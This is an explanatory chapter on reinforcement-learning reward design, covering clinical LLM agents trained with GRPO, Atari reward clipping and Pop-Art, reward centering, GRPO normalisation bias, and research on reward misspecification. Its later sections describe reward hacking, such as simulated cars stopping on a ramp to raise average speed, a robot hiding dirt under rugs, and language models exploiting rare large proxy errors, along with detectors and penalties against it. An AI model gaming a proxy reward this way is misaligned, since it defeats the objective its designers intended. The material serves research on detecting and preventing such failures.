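Developers often train language-model agents only on the final outcome, such as a correct answer, a passed test or a trading profit. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested whether such a reward trains an agent to gather enough evidence before acting. They trained a medical language model with 4 billion parameters on simulated patients. In the diagnostic task, the agent can ask about 18 findings before it chooses one of five actions, such as emergency treatment. Its reward is the value of that action given the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question, so an action worth 0.90 after three questions gives a reward of 0.81.

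The training algorithm, GRPO, generates eight conversations for each patient and strengthens the behaviour in those that received higher rewards than the others. Under the outcome-only reward, every question in a conversation gets the same credit, whether it was decisive or irrelevant.

The second version added a bonus for information. The simulator's probabilities are known, so Murphy and Saenz could calculate how uncertain a perfect reasoner would be about the patient's condition after each answer. They measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the condition is certain. The bonus for each question was the reduction in entropy multiplied by a weight λ.

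They trained both versions on 300 simulated patients with three random seeds, then tested them without the bonus on 60 others. The agent had 12 attempts at each case. In the table, an attempt is near-optimal if it earned within 0.03 of what the best possible procedure would earn.

| Agent | Average reward | Moderate-risk cases with a near-optimal attempt | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 26% | 2.5 |
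| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Outcome reward plus information bonus | 0.313 | 67% | 2.1 |

The bonus helped most with the 35 moderate-risk cases. The difference in average reward is about as large as the variation between seeds. The test set contained only two high-risk patients, too few to show which version handles emergencies better. For one of them, the best procedure is to ask about four findings and start emergency treatment, which earns 0.83. In half of its attempts on this patient, an outcome-only agent asked one question, admitted the patient without emergency treatment and earned 0.17.

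Murphy and Saenz conclude that final outcomes are not enough to train reliable agents. For the diagnostic task, however, their own calculations suggest that the agent asked too few questions because it learned poorly, not because the outcome reward encouraged haste. A perfect optimiser of that reward would ask an average of 3.9 questions, so the reward already favours careful questioning.

The information bonus doesn't solve the credit problem the way reward redistribution does. When its parts are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving λ times the difference between the starting and final uncertainty. The final uncertainty depends on when the agent stops, so the bonus changes the objective, as a non-zero potential at the end of an episode does. Murphy and Saenz don't claim otherwise. GRPO also uses only the total reward for each conversation, so if the bonus had cancelled completely,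 all eight conversations with a patient would have received the same extra amount, with no effect on training.

The weight λ therefore has to suit the task. In a second task, the agent chose the dose of a blood thinner after asking about risks of clotting and bleeding. A useful question reduced the entropy by about 0.33, so its bonus offsets the 0.03 penalty for asking only if λ is at least about 0.09.

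| λ | Questions per case | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | −0.091 |

The best procedure asks 3.0 questions on these cases. With λ = 0.1, the agent asked nearly that many but earned less than it did without a bonus. Asking questions could help only a little in this task, since even perfect questioning improves on the best fixed dose by only 0.075. These results come from a single seed.

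In a third task, the agent reviewed prescription refill requests. Murphy and Saenz first trained it on examples of careful questioning, then applied reinforcement learning. With the outcome reward, the average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the number of questions fell from 2.8 to 1.3, and the reward on the seven high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. With the information bonus, the high-risk reward was barely better, at 0.043.

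Neither kind of reward can strengthen an action that the agent never tries. When Murphy and Saenz removed all high-risk patients from the examples for the diagnostic task, the resulting model never chose emergency treatment. When they kept 30 percent of those patients, the model chose emergency treatment in 21 percent of sampled conversations, but reinforcement learning still didn't reliably correct its weakness on high-risk cases.

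## Clipped and rescaled scores in Atari games

Shaping and redistribution change when an agent receives its reward. Researchers also change the size of rewards, usually to keep training stable, which can unintentionally change the goal. The best-known example comes from the Atari games on which DeepMind tested its agents from 2013.

### Every gain counts as one

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced DQN, the algorithm behind Théate and Ernst's stock trader. They trained it on seven games from screen images alone, with the same network and settings for each. The natural reward was the change in the game's score, but the scale of scores varies widely between games. A point in Pong adds 1 to the score, while a single event in another game can add hundreds or thousands.

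The network learns by correcting its prediction errors, and larger errors cause larger corrections. A learning rate that suits Pong would therefore produce corrections that are too large in a high-scoring game. To prevent this, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. Later versions of DQN clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when scores are whole numbers.

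Mnih and colleagues warned that clipping kept their agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. They still evaluated it on the games' real scores, and it beat earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

Clipping makes an agent maximise how often it scores instead of how many points it gets. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost is worth between 200 and 1,600 (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018, *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*). Suppose an agent could eat five pellets in the time it takes to catch a 1,600-point ghost. The ghost is worth 32 times as many points as the five pellets, but after clipping it earns a reward of 1 and the pellets earn 5 in total. In DeepMind's tests, the clipped agent ate pellets and did not chase ghosts.

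### Rescaling instead of clipping

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) proposed an alternative to clipping called Pop-Art. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets Y that DQN moves its value estimates towards, and trains the network to predict the normalised target (Y − μ)/σ. Multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ converts the prediction back into points.

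On its own, this would cause a new problem. Suppose the network's output for some action is 2 when μ = 50 and σ = 10, so it predicts 70 points. A few high scores then raise μ to 60 and σ to 20. The same output would now mean 100 points, although the agent has learned nothing new about that action. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same moment:

new output = (σ_old × old output + μ_old − μ_new) / σ_new = (20 + 50 − 60) / 20 = 0.5

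The prediction is still 0.5 × 20 + 60 = 70 points.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Pop-Art on 57 games with an improved version of DQN. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical size of the network's corrections varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could suit every game. Clipping reduced the factor to nearly 10,000, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than 100. The table gives some of the real scores.

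| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,412 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and nearly doubled its score. It did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. The clipped agent got a higher game score on the other 25, even though it was trained on a distorted version of that score.

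In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which brings many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. The unclipped reward was therefore also a proxy for the real goal, the score for the whole game.

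The Pop-Art agent scored below random play in Star Gunner, probably for a different reason. An agent that had learned to pursue points too greedily should still have beaten random play, so this looks like a failure to learn. Clipping also benefits from the games' design. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that collecting many rewards of any size is a good strategy in many Atari games. Designers can't count on this in other environments.

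According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Pohlen and colleagues got better results than Pop-Art on unclipped Atari scores by compressing large value estimates more than small ones, and later agents such as Agent57 adopted their method instead. Compression preserves the order of outcomes that are certain, but when chance plays a part, averaging compressed values makes an agent cautious, as averaging the square root of wealth did in the repeated coin bet.

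### Which changes are harmless

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c multiplies every policy's expected cumulative reward by c. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the goal stays the same.

Rescaling rewards may still cause learning to fail. Van Hasselt and colleagues calculate that doubling the targets quadruples the corrections to the network's lower layers. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that a standard agent scored 0.993 on Catch, a simple game of catching falling objects. When all rewards were multiplied by 1,000, the same agent scored 0.002, while a version with Pop-Art scored 0.996. When rewards were divided by 1,000, both versions played about as badly as a random player.

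The rule also requires multiplying everything the agent maximises. To encourage exploration, many algorithms add a small entropy bonus for acting unpredictably. If the reward shrinks and the bonus doesn't, the agent has more reason to act at random. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a reward learned from people's comparisons, which has no natural scale. The researchers set its standard deviation to 0.05 and noted that they could have adjusted the learning rate and the entropy bonus instead.

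Adding a constant b to every reward is less safe. Over an episode of N steps, it adds

b + γb + γ²b + … + γᴺ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

Adding a constant b to every reward in an endless task raises the discounted return of every policy by b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the task ends after N steps and the agent's actions affect N, the constant also favors longer episodes when b is positive and shorter ones when b is negative.

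Suppose a robot gets +10 for reaching a goal 30 steps away and −10 for falling into a pit 2 steps away. The episode ends when either happens, or after 100 steps. The table shows the total reward without discounting.

| Behaviour | Steps | Original reward | With −1 per step | With +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 30 | **+10** | −20 | +40 |
| Fall into the pit | 2 | −10 | **−12** | −8 |
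| Wander until time runs out | 100 | 0 | −100 | **+100** |

A designer might add the step penalty to make the robot hurry, but at −1 per step the quickest way to stop losing points is to fall into the pit. Reaching the goal remains the best choice only if the penalty is below about 0.71 per step. Even a penalty of 0.5 can cause trouble during training, because a robot that still needs 60 steps to find the goal would total −20 by going there and −11 by falling into the pit. Potential-based bonuses avoid this problem because they cancel out by the end of the episode.

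Unless all of a game's rewards are the same size, as in Pong, clipping them is not equivalent to multiplying them by a constant or adding a constant to them. Clipping therefore changes the ranking of some sequences of play, by Skalse and Abate's theorem.

### When the unit of reward changes during training

A stationary reward gives the same number for the same state and action throughout training. Dividing each reward by a running standard deviation makes it non-stationary, because the divisor changes. The agent then compares estimates that it learned at different times, and therefore on different scales, which can distort the comparison even though the divisor is always positive.

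For example, an agent might try action A early in training, when σ = 10, receive 100 points, and record a value of 10. Later, when σ has risen to 100, it tries action B, receives 500 points, and records a value of 5. The agent now prefers A, which earns a fifth as many points, until it has tried A often enough to correct the old value. Algorithms that store past experience can have the same problem. DQN's memory held the last million steps, and if it had stored rewards after dividing them by σ, it would have mixed rewards on many different scales.

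Pop-Art avoids this problem because it leaves the reward unchanged and normalises only the network's targets. When σ rises from 10 to 100, the adjustment to the last layer changes A's value from 10 to 1, below B's 5. In a separate test, van Hasselt and colleagues trained networks to read binary numbers, nearly all below 1,024, with 65,535 appearing once every 1,000 examples. A network that normalised its targets without adjusting its last layer made large errors on the small numbers after each appearance of 65,535, while the full method performed much better.

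A changing environment is a different problem from a drifting divisor. If a stock stops following its old pattern, buying it has different consequences and the agent should revise its policy, but if only the divisor drifts, the best policy stays the same. The designer also knows exactly how the divisor changed and can correct for it, while nobody can calculate a correction for a changed market. The differential Sharpe ratio has both problems when its running averages drift in a changing market.

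### Subtracting the average reward

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy of an endless task unchanged, but it can make that policy much harder to learn. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Reward Centering* with a loop of three states, from A to B to C and back to A. The step from A to B earns 3 and the others earn nothing, so the average reward is 1 per step.

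| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| Value with γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Value with γ = 0.99, average reward subtracted | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

With γ = 0.99, every value contains the same offset of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. An agent chooses actions by comparing values, which differ here by only about 1 or 2, so a small percentage error in estimating the offset can hide the differences. Reward centering removes the offset by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward.

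Naik and colleagues tested centering on a queue where an agent accepts or rejects arriving jobs of different priority. With γ = 0.999, a standard agent learned values of around 1,434, while an agent with centering learned values of around 0.5. Centering matched or improved performance at every discount factor tested. They also added constants between −8 and 8 to all the rewards, which greatly changed how fast the standard agent learned but had little effect on the agent with centering.

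The centred reward isn't stationary either, because the estimated average changes as the agent improves. Naik and colleagues found that this adds some noise to learning. But an error of k in the average shifts every state's value by the same k/(1 − γ), so once the estimates settle, the error doesn't favour any action.

Subtracting the average reward isn't safe in tasks where episodes end. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. Subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward zero, so the rewards no longer encourage the agent to reach the goal.

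*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) later combined centering with several widely used algorithms. On simulated robots that run without resets, the average improvement in reward rate ranged from 9 to 158 percent. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) builds on the same idea for cars that coordinate their driving.

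### One scale for each task

Scaling each Atari game's rewards differently is harmless when a separate agent plays each game. When a single agent uses one network for all 57, the scale of each game's rewards determines how much that game influences training. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), the agent normalises each game separately so that all have similar influence. Trained on unclipped scores, it reached a median of 101 percent of human performance, while the same agent without PopArt stayed close to 0 percent.

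Language-model training raises the same issue with questions in place of games. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe GRPO, the algorithm that trained the clinical agents, as one of the two methods that dominate the field. For each question, GRPO generates a group of answers and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

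advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Subtracting the mean reward is harmless, since it compares each answer with others to the same question. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every question its own scale. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, because nearly all their answers get the same reward and the standard deviation is therefore small.

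Suppose each of eight answers earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If four are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If seven are right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the one wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the total update for a question is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards if the method divides by that deviation, as GRPO does, and to the square of the deviation if it doesn't. Other things being equal, the group with seven right answers therefore has 66 percent of the influence of an evenly split group under GRPO, rather than the 44 percent it should have. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, concludes that GRPO puts most emphasis on questions that are almost decided, which is true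 of the odd answer out but not of the whole group.

With large groups, GRPO gives each question an extra weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on that question. Integrating this weight from 0 to p gives 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over all questions, whereas the designer presumably wants to maximise the average of p.

Suppose training could raise the success rate from 50 to 56 percent on one question or from 5 to 9 percent on another. The first improvement adds more correct answers, but it counts for 0.120 on GRPO's scale, while the second counts for 0.158. Raising an easy question from 91 to 95 percent counts for the same amount as the second. The average success rate and GRPO's objective are both highest when the model answers everything correctly, so they differ only in how they rank imperfect models.

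Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. In very large groups, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent would supply 13.9 percent of the training signal without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the share rose less, from 14.3 to 17.0 percent, because groups with all answers right or all wrong provide no signal.

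### Does the bias do any harm?

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division. It also removes a second bias by no longer dividing by an answer's length, which made the penalty per word smaller for long wrong answers. Models trained with the corrected version performed about as well on reasoning as those trained with the original, and their wrong answers were much shorter. The shorter answers probably come from fixing the length bias, so this experiment provides little evidence about the weighting of questions.

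Another remedy is to divide by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch of questions. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that this leaves the best policy of each update unchanged, because every question is scaled by the same factor. The standard deviation still drifts during training, but this only makes some updates larger than others.

Direct comparisons on mathematics problems have found little difference:

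- *Magistral* (2025) reports that its developers adopted a shared scale because of the bias, but saw no significant difference between dividing by group, dividing by batch and not dividing at all.
- Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared the same three options on a model with 8 billion parameters and found similar performance. They chose the batch-wide scale as theoretically sound and marginally better.
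- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that removing both biases in a model with 1 billion parameters raised accuracy from 52.6 percent to 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two runs, a gain no larger than the variation between runs.

The extra weight may be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which gave each of 6,000 questions its own one-parameter model, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of questions to 99 percent, compared with 88 percent without the division. Removing the division at least halves every update, so at the same learning rate the model learns more slowly on all questions, which may explain part of the gap.

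Dropping the division can also hurt training when an agent has several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) describes models trained to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the correct format. In a small model, 76 percent of answers were correctly formatted with the division and 0 percent without it. The share rose to 81 percent when each reward was normalised separately before they were added. Separate normalisation again gives each reward its own scale, so it also changes the trade-off between them.

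The bias does the most harm when a model has to report probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is 80 percent. A model that forecasts rain with probability p receives a reward of −(1 − p)² if it rains and −p² if it stays dry. Its average reward is highest when it reports the true probability, p = 0.8.

Suppose the model's forecasts of rain for one day range from 78 to 82 percent. If it rains, the higher forecasts earn slightly more, and the rewards span 0.016. If it stays dry, the lower forecasts earn more, and the rewards span 0.064. Rain is four times as likely but shifts the forecast only a quarter as much, so the two effects balance. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the two shifts equal in size. Because rain is still four times as likely, training then keeps raising the forecast towards certainty.

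*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this overconfidence in models trained with GRPO, and well-calibrated predictions without the division. Ye, Zhang and colleagues extended the analysis in *AlphaBet* (2026) to questions with more than two outcomes, where the division can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability between outcomes. They trained an agent to search the news and forecast real events. The division made the agent's probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the outcome it rated most likely occurred, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

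## Simulated traffic, epidemics and insulin pumps with a wrong reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately trained agents on wrong rewards in four simulators and measured how well the agents met the intended objective as they became more capable. In a simulator, they could write the intended objective as a formula, called the true reward, and calculate it without ever giving it to the agent.

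### Nine wrong rewards

In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. It observes only its own cars and the ones directly ahead of and behind them. The epidemic agent sees daily test results for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing on a five-level scale. The insulin agent reads a diabetic patient's glucose level every five minutes and chooses a dose. The fourth simulator is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river and shooting enemies.

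Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards with errors in weighting, quantity or scope. They trained networks of many sizes on each, with parameter counts varying by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Simulator | Intended objective | Error in the proxy reward | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Penalty on acceleration too small | No |
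| Traffic | Same | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Weight on health too small | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth flying | Weight on smooth flying too small | No |
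| Riverraid | Points | Rewards survival, penalises shooting | No |
| Insulin | Low cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Yes, gradually |

Training time, precision of control and quality of observation mattered as well as model size. In Riverraid, an agent with too little incentive to fly smoothly first improved on the true reward and then got worse with more training. In the traffic simulator, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing in the epidemic simulator, which gave the agent a better view of infections, also lowered the true reward slightly.

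Some of these failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger epidemic networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because strict rules are unpopular when few people are visibly ill. The larger insulin networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices in the study, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, but many patients would still choose it.

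### The car that stopped on the ramp

In the traffic simulation, cars join a motorway from a ramp, and the proxy reward is average speed instead of commute time. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway a little. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp. The cars on the motorway, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

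Suppose nine cars on a 5-kilometre stretch of road slow from 25 to 20 metres per second to let in a tenth, and all ten then drive at 20. The average speed is 20 metres per second, and every trip takes 250 seconds. If the tenth car stops instead, the others keep driving at 25 and the average speed is higher, at 22.5. The nine trips take 200 seconds each, but if the tenth car needs an hour, the average trip takes 540 seconds. Stopping one of the ten cars lowers the average speed by at most a tenth, however long the delay adds to the average trip time.

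Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions. The agent merged up to a certain network size, beyond which the proxy reward jumped and the true reward collapsed. One likely reason is that the agent could not shift gradually from merging to blocking. A car that merges hesitantly holds up the motorway more than one that merges briskly, so intermediate strategies may score worse than either extreme. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of the collapse.

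### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

In practice, the true reward may be impossible to measure, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by their behaviour. Their trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network that behaved acceptably. At regular steps in a run, the detector compared the actions that the trusted policy and the policy under test took in the same situation. Its score was either the average or the range of the differences.

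The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random bad policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50 percent.

| Case | Policies tested | Bad ones | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81% | 76% |
| Motorway merge, speed near the merge only | 16 | 9 | 75% | 57% |
| Motorway merge, speed for commute time | 23 | 7 | 55% | 71% |
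| Motorway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 13 | 6 | 60% | 88% |

Neither method works well everywhere, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which to use. The averaging method performed close to chance for the cars on the ramp. The samples are also very small. The epidemic test has only 42 pairs of one bad and one acceptable policy, so changing the ranking of one pair shifts the result by 2.4 percentage points.

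*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports better figures for a set of six detectors in 15 environments. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4 percent of the detectors' alarms were correct, and they caught 81.7 percent of the bad episodes. But two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which makes the task much easier than the one Pan and colleagues set.

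A designer who knows every possible trick can limit their effect instead of only raising an alarm. In the cleaning simulation by Osei, the robot delivers each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor, hides it under a rug, or keeps it on board until the end. The last two are tricks, so the rise in the sensor's count always equals deliveries plus tricks. It was 0 + 2 = 2 for the robot trained on the sensor alone and 2 + 1 = 3 for the one trained with penalties. If the simulator ended an episode after K tricks, deliveries could fall at most K short of the rise in the count. Designers can rarely count tricks this exactly in real tasks.

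### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that need no monitoring. They call a proxy hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when their true rewards differ, but it never ranks them in the opposite order.

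The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

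Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to also clean the attic is worth 1.5 to the owner on average but scores 0.5 on the proxy. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

An unhackable proxy never disagrees with the true reward about which of two policies is better. Unless one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal, such a proxy must give every policy the same score as the true reward after rescaling. The two rewards share a best and a worst policy, and rescaling can set their scores to 1 and 0 on both rewards. Suppose another policy then scored 0.6 on the true reward and 0.8 on the proxy. An agent that followed the best policy with a probability of 70 percent and the worst one otherwise would score 0.7 on both. Switching to this mixture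 would raise the true reward and lower the proxy, so the two rewards would disagree.

Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that can't remember an initial coin toss. The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that score close to the best possible on the proxy, or only policies that act almost without randomness. But useful unhackable proxies exist when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, such as all those that never act at random.

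Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very strict. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy leaves the dishes dirty and solves climate change, even though no agent would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no harm as networks grew, but the theorem still applies to them.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

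Optimizing a hackable proxy can do a lot of good before it does harm, as a small example shows in the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues, where policies are points and rewards are directions. Suppose a cleaning robot's battery lets it vacuum for up to 4 hours a day, and it can lay rugs over dirt for up to 6. Its sensor gives 2 points per hour of vacuuming and 1 per hour of laying rugs. The owner also values vacuuming at 2 points an hour but loses 1 point for each hour of laying rugs.

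| Stage of training | Hours vacuuming | Hours laying rugs | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway to the battery limit | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Battery limit | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Later | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Highest proxy reward | 4 | 6 | 14 | 2 |

The proxy rises fastest if the robot adds two hours of vacuuming for each hour of laying rugs. This direction also raises the owner's reward, because the angle between the two rewards is 53 degrees, which is less than 90. At the battery limit, the robot can raise the proxy only by laying more rugs, and each extra hour of laying rugs lowers the owner's reward by one point.

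Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule watches how quickly the proxy improves. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when

(rise in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

The proxy's arrow, (2, 1), has length √5 ≈ 2.24. With θ = 53 degrees, the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79. Up to the battery limit, the proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance, so training continues. After that it rises by only 1, so the rule stops training at the peak of 6. The best possible policy, 4 hours of vacuuming and no rugs, is worth 8, but training never passes through it.

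If the true angle is no larger than θ, the true reward can't fall before the rule stops training. For an optimiser whose progress on the proxy steadily slows, the rule also stops at the point on the optimiser's path with the best worst-case reward over all goals within that angle. Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule in all 30,400 of their artificial tests, and it prevented every fall in true reward.

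The rule loses true reward because it guards against goals that the designer doesn't have. Suppose the owner valued rugs at half a point an hour. Training to the end would be worth 11 points, but a designer who still allowed for 53 degrees would stop at 9. In the experiments, stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. In random networks, where the average loss was 10 percent, half of the runs lost almost nothing.

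If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a limited number of expert judgements of the true reward. They found larger falls when the rewards were further apart and when agents gave more weight to the future. The number of states made no detectable difference.

### Proxies that match the goal only in ordinary behaviour

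Designers usually know only that the proxy and the goal tend to rise together in ordinary behaviour, not an angle between them that covers every possible policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this correlation. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

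When people drive, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But people hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so this correlation doesn't show what happens if they do. Pan and colleagues instead measured correlations in their agents' own runs. Most were strongly positive, even for agents that had lost true reward, but the correlation was negative for the cars on the ramp.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

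true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Chi-squared (χ²) measures how much more often the new policy reaches situations that are rare under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 1. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.35. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

The formula suggests subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward. Developers of language models usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which averages the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy's actions are than the old one's. Laidlaw and colleagues change two things about this:

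- Their penalty grows faster with rarity. If an agent spends 10 percent of its time in situations where the base policy spends 0.1 percent, χ² is about 9.8 but the KL divergence is only 0.37.
- It covers the situations that the agent reaches as well as its actions. An insulin agent that gives slightly less than usual at every step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range.

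Their experiments, revised in 2025, reused three of Pan and colleagues' simulators. In the insulin simulator, the true reward was patient health and the proxy prioritized saving money. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 |
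| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 |
| Proxy reward, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.7 | −43.4 |

The collapse without a penalty confirms the 2022 finding. The usual KL penalty prevented the collapse but hardly improved on the base policy in two of the three simulators. The χ² penalty helped in all three, though the epidemic agent still did far worse than one trained on the true reward. These figures overstate how well each penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer usually can't measure true reward.

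### Rare and enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. It calls the error heavy-tailed if the chance that the error exceeds a given value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows.

Suppose the error in the proxy reward exceeds 1,000 for one answer in a million and exceeds a million for one answer in a trillion. If a language model gives answers of the first kind 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.08. If it instead gives answers of the second kind once in 100,000 times, its reward rises by the same amount, but the divergence is 0.00015. The model can therefore get the same increase with a smaller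 KL penalty by exploiting more extreme errors, even though its answers are on average no better than before.

Normally distributed errors don't allow this, because raising their average by 10 standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 50. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes the true reward arbitrarily high.

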